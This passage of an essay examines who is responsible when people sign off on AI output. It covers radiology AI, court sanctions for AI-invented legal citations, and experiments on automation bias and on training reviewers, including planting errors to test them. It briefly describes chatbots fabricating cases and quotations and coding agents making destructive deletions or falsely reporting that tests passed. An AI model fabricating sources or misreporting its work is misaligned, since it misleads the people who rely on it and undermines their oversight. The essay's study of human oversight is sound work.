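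Baird's claim about over-testing is an opinion, and none of these experiments measured which tests radiologists order. In MASAI, radiologists recalled 8% more women in the AI group, which could be chance, and false alarms did not increase. But Sweden compensates injured patients mainly through an insurance scheme that doesn't require proof of negligence, so Swedish radiologists have less to fear from disagreeing with the AI than American radiologists do.

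*Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of American breast imaging specialists in which over 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. Some institutions, it adds, keep the AI's findings permanently on the stored images, where a patient's lawyer can find them. Deleting these records would make it harder to measure how often the AI and the radiologists are wrong. A better remedy is for the hospital to also measure and record the tool's false discovery rate on its own patients. If most flags are false, that figure helps explain why a careful radiologist overrode one, and if few are, it rightly makes an override harder to defend.

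Reading the scan before consulting the AI may protect the radiologist in court and, in Fogliato's study, took no extra time. The legal benefit depends on the radiologist actually reading the scan first. If a hospital merely required radiologists to click "normal" before seeing the AI's answer, the click would serve only as a liability shield, and the time stamps would reveal that.

### From mock jurors to real courts

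The mock jurors read a short text and answered alone. Real jurors hear experts from both sides, get instructions from a judge and argue with each other. They also see the scan. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on how hard it is to persuade jurors to excuse a miss once someone has pointed out the abnormality and they can see it themselves. All the radiologists in these experiments might therefore do worse in a real trial. Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of their participants for failing questions about the text, but including them did not change the results.

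The percentages also describe individual jurors, and the differences between the percentages can grow when jurors are grouped into juries. If real jurors leaned the same way as those in the 2026 study, a randomly drawn jury of twelve would start with a majority for the patient about 94% of the time after a single reading, but only about 47% of the time after two. How deliberation would change those majorities is unknown. The direction of these results is more trustworthy than their size.

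No court appears to have published a malpractice ruling on a radiologist's use of modern AI. AJMC's legal guide from March 2026 cites none, and relies instead on general doctrine and the juror experiments. Most malpractice claims settle privately, and those that reach court take years. Berlin's older figures suggest the wait may not be long. The first lawsuit he found over CT came eight years after the technology was introduced, and the first over MRI came after four. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* reports that 71.3% of radiology claims involve a diagnostic error, and a stored AI finding would be obvious evidence in such a dispute.

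There has been one real case of rubber-stamped radiology reports, though people drafted them, not software. The Radiology Group, a company in Atlanta, had contractors in India draft reports for American radiologists to check and sign. According to *U.S. Attorney Announces $3.1 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Radiology Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York), one radiologist allegedly signed over 100,000 reports and often approved CT drafts in under 30 seconds. The company admitted that this radiologist had repeatedly approved reports without looking at the relevant images, and that it had failed to ensure a meaningful review.

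The radiologist who signed each report was responsible for its content, but the company and its chief executive agreed in 2024 to pay the $3.1 million. Because the government sued over false billing, it, like the patients suing Cigna, did not have to show that a careful review would have changed the result. It had paid for a licensed radiologist's review and, in some cases, had not received one. A hospital that bills for a radiologist's reading when the radiologist has only clicked through an AI's draft could face the same argument.

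## Lawyers who sign filings drafted by AI

A radiologist who signs a report is responsible for it, but few rules specify how much work the radiologist must do before signing. US court rules are more specific about what lawyers must do. Since 2023, judges have applied those rules to lawyers whose AI tools generated fake cases, and have had to decide whom to penalize when nobody checked the cases.

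### What a signature certifies

At least one lawyer must sign every motion in a US federal civil case, unless the party has no lawyer. Under Counsel Stack's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*, a lawyer who presents a paper to the court certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments are "warranted by existing law" or by a serious argument for changing the law. An invented case is not existing law, and a lawyer who cites one without looking it up has made little or no inquiry.

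In *Business Guides* (1991), Justice O'Connor wrote for the Supreme Court that signers must meet an objective standard. A signer's honest belief that a filing is sound is not enough if a reasonable signer would have acted differently. This standard resembles negligence, except that nobody has to prove that a bad citation changed the result of the case.

In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the Court read an earlier version of Rule 11 as allowing courts to punish only the individual signer, because the signer's duty was personal and could not be delegated. Since the rule was amended in 1993, courts must normally hold the firm jointly responsible as well, and they may punish anyone else who is responsible for the violation. The signer still has a personal duty, which software cannot take over because it is not an attorney of record and has no law licence that could be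 revoked.

A lawyer can sign a filing with almost no effort, by authorizing it through their electronic court account with their name in the signature block. Richmond (2025), in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*, observes that lawyers often sign without considering what their signature means.

England has no exact equivalent of Rule 11, but its professional codes have much the same effect. Barristers must not recklessly mislead a court or draft arguments they don't consider properly arguable. Solicitors have similar duties and remain accountable for work others do on their behalf.

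### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, was not admitted to the federal court that took over the case, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the papers while Schwartz kept doing the work. Because Schwartz's research subscription gave him limited access to federal cases, he asked ChatGPT for some, and it made them up.

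According to Judge Castel's order in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), LoDuca read the document for flow and large grammatical errors before he signed it, but opened none of the cases it cited. He was complacent because he trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years, rather than the machine.

Avianca's lawyers soon reported that they couldn't find the cases. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it. When the court demanded copies of the cases, LoDuca signed an affidavit that Schwartz had written, with excerpts from ChatGPT attached. LoDuca also got extra time by claiming to be on vacation, when Schwartz was the one away.

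Because Castel had raised the matter himself, precedent in his circuit required him to find bad faith before imposing sanctions. He reasoned that a poor inquiry might be merely unreasonable rather than in bad faith, but LoDuca had made no inquiry. Castel distinguished an earlier case in which a court had spared an associate from sanctions for signing a false complaint. That associate had relied on the client's sworn statement and the firm's files, with no reason to doubt them.

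Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly. He wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem when Avianca first raised it.

### Ayinde and the heads of chambers

The High Court in London dealt with two such cases together in Sharp's judgment in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). Sarah Forey, a pupil (trainee) barrister, had cited five nonexistent cases in a homeless man's claim for housing. She denied using AI. The court thought she had either invented the citations deliberately or used AI and was lying about it.

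In the second case, a client claiming £89.4 million did his own legal research with AI tools, and his solicitor relied on it without checking it. Of 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist, including one attributed to the judge considering the application.

The court held that lawyers who rely on AI research have the same duty to check it as lawyers who rely on a trainee's work. Because professional bodies' many warnings had not been enough, the judges also called on managing partners and heads of chambers (the groups in which barristers practise) to take "practical and effective measures". At similar hearings in future, the court can ask whether they did so. Britain's financial regulators make similar demands of senior bankers.

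Forey said nobody had checked her written work, but her chambers disputed this. The court decided not to start contempt proceedings against her, partly because a case against her alone could not deal with possible failings by those who trained her and gave her work. It asked the barristers' regulator to examine how she had been supervised as well as her conduct.

Sunnelah Hussain, a paralegal at the law centre that had hired Forey, nearly became a moral crumple zone. She had emailed the other side a letter that dismissed the fake cases as "cosmetic errors", so she appeared to be its author. Internal emails later showed that Forey had drafted it and Hussain's supervisor had approved it. Hussain had asked Forey for the cases several times. The court found her blameless, but it saw those emails only because the client had given up his right to keep them confidential.

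Ahmed and Akhter report in *Managing AI at the coalface* that the Civil Justice Council, which advises on English court procedure, has set up a working group to consider rules on AI in court documents.

### ABA Formal Opinion 512

The American Bar Association (ABA) writes model ethics rules that most states have adopted in some form. Its Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, explains how those rules apply to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, but courts and state regulators can use it as a standard.

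Under the opinion, competence requires a reasonable understanding of what the lawyer's particular tool can and cannot do, but not expertise in AI. How much lawyers must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate may not have to reread every contract in a large set, which is a sensible use of measured error rates. The opinion makes no such allowance for court filings, where lawyers must check the output, including the citations.

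Managers must set clear policies for using AI, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts, including training, to ensure that lawyers and other staff follow them.

Lawyers who use specialist AI products still need to check the output. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that leading legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Current versions may do better, but a signer can't tell from the brand name whether a particular citation is real.

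### The partner who hadn't read the brief

Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision*, among others, reported in May 2026 that a US judge had held a senior lawyer answerable for a junior colleague's AI error. The order, *Hill v. Workday* (2026), came from the US District Court for the Northern District of California and is dated April 28.

Katherine Cervantes, a lawyer at a small California firm, signed a letter to the court that cited a nonexistent case and misrepresented a real one. The firm used CoCounsel, a research tool sold with the legal database Westlaw. The signature block listed Lenden Webb, the firm's owner, who had neither written nor read the letter. He told the court that a sales representative had said there was "no way" the tool could hallucinate, although he had read the maker's disclaimer about accuracy.

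The letter concerned discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial), and Rule 11 does not cover discovery motions. Magistrate Judge Peter Kang relied instead on the court's inherent powers and its local rules, which incorporate California's ethics rules on supervision. He wrote that lawyers cannot delegate the duty to check filings to other attorneys "or to technology".

Kang fined Webb $1,001 and barred the firm from paying it for him. California lawyers must report most court fines of $1,000 or more to the State Bar, which probably explains the amount. Webb also had to take four hours of classes, two of them on supervision, and circulate the order within his firm. Kang accepted that Webb had improved the firm's training, but was still concerned that he had not described a specific procedure for checking briefs filed under his own name.

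Webb had failed to supervise at all, so the order doesn't make partners automatically liable for every mistake by an associate. But Kang wrote that a supervising lawyer should, at a minimum, read every pleading and check its citations. If a partner supervises ten associates who each file three briefs a week, and checking the citations in each brief takes 40 minutes, the checking takes 20 hours a week. A partner who tried to fit that around other work would soon be rubber-stamping too. The firm would do better to give the task to someone with enough time and the authority to hold back a filing.

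Kang contrasted Webb with William Lunsford, a partner and practice group leader whose name was on two motions with bad citations from ChatGPT in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025). Lunsford admitted doing very little to check his team's filings. The Alabama judge thought a fine would be too weak, so she publicly reprimanded Lunsford and two colleagues and removed them from the case. She did not punish their firm, which had an AI policy and had warned its lawyers. Another judge, in *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research* (2025), wrote that a firm's lack of an AI policy "implicates it".

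Rewarding firms for having AI policies is reasonable if the policies change what lawyers do. Otherwise a firm can escape liability by showing the judge its policy and leaving its lawyers to take the punishment.

### How judges divide the penalty

Judges now often assess each lawyer separately. In a Kansas patent case, the lawyer who took responsibility for the false citations had to pay $5,000 and lost his admission to the court, according to Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026). Two of his co-counsel had to pay $3,000 each. In Delaware, a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third received the filing at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

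| Case | Drafter or lead lawyer | Other lawyers | Firm or employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata* (2023) | Jointly liable for $5,000 | Signer jointly liable for the same $5,000 | Jointly liable for the same $5,000 |
| *Ayinde* (2025) | £2,000 and referral to regulator | Solicitor referred to regulator | Law centre: £2,000 |
| Kansas patent case (2026) | $5,000 and loss of admission | $3,000 each for two co-counsel | One co-counsel had to certify internal procedures |
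| *Hill v. Workday* (2026) | Sanctioned separately in 2025 | Supervisor: $1,001 | Barred from paying the supervisor's fine |

Joint liability, as in *Mata*, works much like vicarious liability because the firm can pay the whole amount. Kang's order prevents the firm from doing so, which makes it a better way to make a supervisor take notice, but it would be a poor way to compensate anyone who had suffered a large loss.

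Sparing the Delaware lawyer is harder to justify. He was local counsel, a lawyer an out-of-state team hires partly for his knowledge of the court and its rules. The draft's late arrival left him less time to check it, but he could have asked for an extension or refused to file. If lateness becomes an excuse, lead lawyers have less reason to send drafts early.

The largest penalties often include the other side's costs. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes an appeal in which each lawyer had to pay $15,000, plus double costs and more than $30,000 for their opponents' legal fees.

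Sanctions against lawyers can also harm their clients. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York federal judge imposed a case-ending sanction because a lawyer kept filing false citations, according to National Law Review's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks of Using Unchecked AI in Litigation* (2026). The client loses the case under such a sanction, although few clients could have spotted the fake citations. The client can sue the lawyer for malpractice, but would have to show that the case was otherwise winnable.

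### 2,184 cases and the question of deterrence

The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It listed 129 cases in May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* (2025), and 1,545 by June 4, 2026, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). By October 10 it listed 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill (2026). The database grew by a little under four cases a day between May 2025 and June 2026, and by five a day from then until October.

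These figures show that publicity and fines have not stopped the problem. Willison (2025), the software developer who questioned Anthropic's results, hoped in 2023 that news coverage of *Mata* would keep other lawyers from repeating the mistake. Two years later he called this naive.

Penalties may still be having an effect despite these figures. Nobody publishes the number of filings drafted with AI, so the error rate is unknown. If that number grew tenfold while the number of fakes grew fivefold, the error rate would have halved. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* counts decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on invented material, plus some in which AI use was only alleged. The total therefore also rises when judges get better at spotting fakes. It includes cases involving people without lawyers, who have no licence to lose, and omits fakes that nobody noticed.

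The fines look too small to deter anyone by themselves. Suppose a brief has 20 citations and it takes two minutes to confirm that each case exists. The check takes 40 minutes, which costs $200 at $300 an hour. If one unchecked brief in a hundred leads to a $3,000 fine, the expected fine is only $30. If each such brief costs the other side $30,000 in fees, as in the appeal above, the expected harm is $300. Skipping the check would be negligent under Hand's test, because checking costs less than the expected harm, but it would still save the lawyer money. Making lawyers pay their opponents' fees narrows the gap between the lawyer's expected loss and the other side's, and so does the threat of professional discipline.

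Some lawyers file false AI citations again even after they have been caught. A New York judge ordered one, apparently the lawyer in *Flycatcher*, to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed him. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that he had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect. Charlotin told AFP for *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that some lawyers who file bad citations still win because they are right on the merits.

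### The engineer's seal and the freelancer's book list

American engineers have a stricter rule for signatures than lawyers do. Engineers may seal plans only if they had "responsible charge" of the work, which state laws generally define as direct control and personal supervision. Reading finished plans and stamping them is normally not enough. LoDuca would have failed this test even if he had looked up every case, because he took no part in the research.

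In 1981 two suspended walkways fell in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. The original design hung both walkways from the ceiling on the same rods. The steel fabricator proposed hanging the lower one from the upper one instead, which doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. The engineering firm stamped the fabricator's drawings without calculating whether those connections would hold.

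Missouri revoked the licences of the project engineer and of Jack Gillum, who had sealed the structural drawings. Both argued that engineers customarily left such connections to the fabricator. A state appeals court upheld the revocations in 1988, ruling that an engineer could not delegate the responsibility that came with the seal.

The seal also gives engineers some power. Builders generally can't get a permit for a large building without sealed plans, so an engineer who refuses to seal them can stop the project. An employer can look for another engineer, but that person will face the same rule.

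In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* published a summer supplement in which Marco Buscaglia recommended 15 books, ten of which did not exist. Buscaglia was a freelancer for King Features, a company that sells ready-made content to newspapers. He admitted that he had used AI and hadn't checked the list, and he took full responsibility. King Features stopped working with him.

Buscaglia deserved some of the blame, since searching for 15 titles takes a few minutes, but not nearly all of it. He had no staff to catch the mistake, and no licensing board had set out what his byline certified or what supervision he should get. The newspaper, which had recently lost about a fifth of its staff to buyouts, assumed that King Features had an editorial process and printed the supplement without its own editors reviewing it. Both companies had more money and people than Buscaglia, and either could have checked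 the list before printing.

### When personal liability is fair

Personal liability seems fair when the signer can check the work with reasonable effort, is paid for their judgment, and may refuse to sign. If checking takes too much work, punishing the signer won't lead to more checking. Payment matters because the client is buying the check, and the fee should cover the signer's time and risk. The right to refuse matters because a signer without it is only recording someone else's decision.

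Partners who sign briefs and engineers in responsible charge usually meet all three conditions. Buscaglia could have checked easily, but he was paid to fill pages, and if he had refused the work, King Features could have given it to another freelancer.

A junior associate under billing pressure is a harder case. Suppose a partner hands her an AI-drafted brief with 20 citations at four in the afternoon and wants it filed by six. She can confirm that the cases exist in 40 minutes, often on free websites, and software can do some of this for her. Pressure to bill doesn't excuse skipping that check. Reading each case to see whether it supports the argument might take 15 minutes, or five hours in all, and she has only two. It would be fair to discipline her for citing a case that doesn't exist, but much less fair to do so for missing that the brief misdescribed a real one.

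Her pay only partly meets the second condition. She earns a professional's salary, but many firms judge associates by the hours they bill. Opinion 512 lets lawyers who charge by the hour bill for time spent reviewing an AI draft, so checking doesn't have to reduce her billed hours, but it will if the client pays a fixed fee, or if the partner cuts the review time from the bill and the firm doesn't credit it to her. A firm that wants its associates to check citations should count that time towards their targets.

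A junior lawyer may refuse to sign, and in some cases she must. The ABA's model rules bind junior lawyers even when they follow orders, except when they accept a supervisor's reasonable answer to an arguable question of professional duty. That exception doesn't cover citing a fake case, because the duty not to do so isn't arguable. Still, she may fear that she will lose the next assignment or her job if she misses the deadline. Debby Day, the Cigna doctor, faced the same kind of pressure from productivity scores.

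The associate therefore meets the first condition for the simplest check but only partly meets the others. Her liability should be limited accordingly, and the partner who set the deadline should be liable for the rest. This is an old idea in American procedure. *Federal Rule 11*, a 1987 guide to avoiding sanctions, says it is more appropriate to punish the "principal rather than the agent" when an associate files a paper on a partner's instructions.

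Associates now also check drafts that partners produce with AI. Jason Greaves, a partner at Binnall Law Group, used Claude to draft a motion in a lawsuit over federal layoffs because time was short. He sent it to an associate for fact-checking and then filed it with fake quotations still in it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case*. Looking up case names won't catch an invented quotation attributed to a real case. The associate would have had to search each decision for the quoted words, which is quick for one quotation but slow for a whole brief.

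An associate who runs out of time can protect herself by telling the partner in writing which citations she has not checked. The partner then has to delay the filing, remove those citations or knowingly take the risk. Hussain's emails cleared her in much the same way, but an associate shouldn't have to depend on a client giving up confidentiality. Firms could note in each filing record who checked the citations and how much time they had.

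## Experiments on training reviewers to catch automated errors

Judges who catch lawyers filing fake citations sometimes send them on a course, as Judge Kang did with Lenden Webb. The EU's AI Act and the American Bar Association also expect people who supervise AI to have some training. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested whether training helps people catch an automated system's mistakes. Some kinds help, but warnings and general courses help much less than practice with real failures.

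The experiments measure omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm, and commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice. A programmer who lets an agent run and overlooks a deletion in its output makes an omission error, and a reviewer who approves an agent's bad action makes a commission error.

### Warnings, partners and accountability

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes two experiments in which students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a reading called for it. An automated aid alerted them to most of these readings. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

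In the first experiment, half of the 80 students had the aid. Of six events that the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the correct readings were on the same screen. Even so, students with the aid responded correctly to more of the 100 events (89 against 84), so removing it would have made overall performance worse.

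The second experiment tested remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Skitka's team told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and another that they must. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" added to every instruction on the screen.

On average, students who could check followed 3.84 of the six wrong instructions, those who had to check followed 3.31, and those who had learned about the errors followed 2.59. The lesson cut commission errors by about a third compared with the first group but had no effect on omission errors. Students who received it still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Requiring students to check made no significant difference, and neither did the word "Verify" or a second person.

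The result for pairs is discouraging for companies that rely on a second sign-off, as Amazon did. But the second student also had multiplication problems to do, and a colleague with no other task might catch more. The students began their test flights soon after the training, so the experiment doesn't show how long the training's effect lasted.

Holding people accountable has had mixed results. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making airline pilots accountable had no significant effect on their errors. Pilots who said they felt accountable did better, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with. Wilkins, in a thesis, cites a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick as evidence that accountability can improve performance. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students used an automated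 aid to tell friendly forces from enemies. Students made more mistakes with a less reliable aid, unless the researchers held them accountable.

BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring study in which it helped to show people ratings on several factors instead of one overall score, but not to remind them that the final decision was theirs. Threatening reviewers with personal liability is therefore an unreliable way to make them catch more errors, whatever its merits as punishment.

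### Hearing about failures and experiencing them

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared warning people about automated errors with letting them experience such errors first-hand. They recruited 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded, to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The students first learned to find faults by themselves in a four-hour session. On another day they learned to use an automated aid that raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair.

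The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. During an hour of training, it worked perfectly for half of them. For the other half, it missed two of the ten faults, and the experimenter gave those students feedback on what they had detected. All the students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid raised no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the last.

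| | Warned only | Warned and experienced missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute when no alarm was showing | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The students who had only heard a warning caught up after one failure during the test. Training with failures had taught the same lesson in a setting where failures did no harm. This matters for anyone supervising an agent, because the first failure on the job might be a deleted database.

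The benefit did not extend to other kinds of failure. Students who had experienced missed alarms checked more often for faults the aid hadn't reported, but were no more careful with its diagnoses. In 2006, Bahner and two colleagues had found the reverse. People who experienced wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but checked no more than others when the aid reported no fault. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function people will rely on. For a coding agent, these might include a destructive command, a file sent to the wrong recipient and a false report that a test had passed.

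Checking more readings did not guarantee that students would catch the error. The students who spotted the wrong diagnosis had examined 89% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it. But about a fifth of those who followed it had looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong. An employer that logs whether its reviewers open the right files is therefore measuring their effort, but a reviewer can open every file and still approve a bad action.

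The groups were so small that one person in a group of 11 changes the result by nine percentage points. Participants were also tested on the same day as they were trained. The finding that practice with failures works better than a warning is plausible and worth acting on, but the percentages would probably differ in an office.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the wider research, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That is right if "prevented" means eliminated. Skitka's lesson and Bahner's practice failures each reduced some errors but did not come close to eliminating them.

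### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a newer trial involving a modern chatbot and 44 physicians in Pakistan. The physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

The experiment ran from June to August 2025. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual references. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to see the chatbot's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, they planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

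Physicians who received unchanged advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received flawed advice on three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The top diagnosis was correct 90.5% of the time in the unchanged-advice group and 76.1% of the time in the flawed-advice group. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the flawed-advice group got about 62% right on the other three.

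In the trial, bad advice still misled physicians who had taken 20 hours of training. The trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so it does not show whether the course helped. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 participants, also enrolled only people who had taken AI training. To test the course, researchers could assign some physicians to take it and others to wait, then give both groups flawed advice.

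Teachers are trying more practical formats. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations, then used an application with a built-in chatbot. Such practice may matter more with language models than with alarms and gauges, because fluent, assured wording may make an answer seem more reliable than it is. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises this concern, though the studies it reviewed had not tested it directly.

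### How a little knowledge of AI can increase reliance

A general introduction to AI might even make people defer to it more. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion that was randomly right or wrong, and participants could change their answer. The researchers also scored each participant's background in AI by combining factual knowledge, familiarity and experience.

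People with the weakest background changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a modest background and fell to 16% among those with the strongest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

The differences are modest, and the researchers did not train anyone, so people with different backgrounds may have differed in other ways. The rates include switches to right answers as well as wrong ones. Only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the results at the top of the scale are based on few people. Still, a short course in AI literacy, of the kind EU law encourages, could move staff from the bottom of this curve to its peak.

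In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the others did so 9.0% of the time. For trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences between the groups. The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often.

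Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education partly explains this encouraging result. But West Point selects its students, and the two surveys took place three years apart. The cadets were also better at the task before any advice appeared, correctly identifying 77% of the practice aircraft, while the comparison group identified 52%. It is doubtful that their AI lessons explain the difference, because AI background did not predict these errors in the adjusted comparison. Military training in decision-making may have helped, or the academy may have admitted people who were already harder to mislead.

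### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

An employer can also change the task so that reviewers have to think before they accept an answer. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca and colleagues tested three of them in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with 199 online workers in the final analysis. The workers looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI offered suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong.

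Some workers saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and others worked without AI. With the forcing designs, workers had to either give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion or click a button to see it.

| | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
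| Found the right ingredient overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Wrong suggestions lowered people's accuracy by 41 points compared with working alone, and the forcing designs recovered 19 of those points. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than a short delay.

Overall accuracy barely changed, which means that the forcing designs also made people reject some good suggestions. By rough calculation, when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient 72% of the time if its suggestion appeared immediately and 67% of the time with a forcing design. That loss is worth accepting for an agent's deletion requests, since wrongly approving a deletion usually does far more harm than wrongly refusing one, but not for routine work where both mistakes do about the same harm.

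Later results are mixed. Answering first had a similar effect on Fogliato's veterinary radiologists. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *To Trust or to Think* found a similar pattern, so these designs may be least effective for the reviewers who most need help.

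According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), earlier work also found that people often considered the most effective cognitive forcing functions frustrating or cumbersome. A company with productivity targets would be tempted to switch them off.

Online workers may defer to AI more than professionals do, because they are paid to finish quickly and have no stake in the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias in studies where experts did tasks from their own work. But experts can also defer to AI when it is wrong, as the radiologists who accepted wrong mammogram ratings did.

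Having reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer is harder with agents than with scans. A radiologist can read the image alone, but a reviewer who had to work out the right command before seeing the agent's would be doing the agent's job. The system might instead ask the reviewer to predict which files or customers the action should affect, then show which ones it would affect, making a mismatch easy to see. This idea is untested and would be practical only for a few important requests a day.

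### Planted threats in airport X-ray screening

Airports train and test their security staff while they work. Real bombs and guns are so rare in luggage that a screener could go years without seeing one. X-ray machines therefore add pictures of these weapons to some images, a method called threat image projection. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) explains that, for cabin bags, the software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports a threat in time, a message explains that it was planted. Otherwise, a message tells them they missed it.

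Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger report that many countries require this system and also use it to identify weak screeners. *Science Security* (2024), a newsletter from the Swiss research centre CASRA, describes a study at one European airport that used 669,168 decisions on planted images by 1,706 screeners over two years, or about 390 decisions per screener.

Each planted threat gives the screener practice and immediate feedback, much like the missed alarms in Bahner's training, but throughout the year. Screeners also see threats more often, which should help against the vigilance decrement. The planted threats measure each screener's catch rate, as the planted commands did in Anthropic's study, but here the feedback also trains the screener. Practice on a computer simulator helps screeners spot planted items too, including kinds they had not practised on.

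The hospital pharmacy from the first section handles 100,000 orders a year, ten of them dangerous. Ten is too few to measure how often any one pharmacist catches them. Planting one bad order among every 50, the ratio in Hofer and Schwaninger's cabin-bag study, would add about 2,000 a year. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them would take only 17 hours a year. The software would have to cancel every planted order, even if a pharmacist approved it.

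The scores are useful only if the planted items are hard enough. Hofer and Schwaninger checked whether screeners' scores on even days matched their scores on odd days. With the standard images for cabin bags, nearly everyone scored high, and the correlation was only 0.33 after seven months (1 would be a perfect match). With a harder set for checked luggage, it was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six. A company that plants only obvious errors will learn almost nothing about individual reviewers, even though their average score will be high.

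A catch rate also means little without the false-alarm rate. In the cabin-bag study, individual screeners flagged between 0% and 19% of bags without a planted threat. For checked luggage, half of the test images showed harmless bags, so the airport could also measure false alarms. An employer testing its reviewers should likewise include unusual but legitimate requests.

Reviewers might also learn to recognize planted errors as fakes. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating artifact effects in threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening*, found visible traces of editing in one in six planted images, but these traces had only a small effect on detection. An agent's requests are text, so their style is easier to copy than an X-ray image's, but it is harder to keep a fake request's details consistent with the real task.

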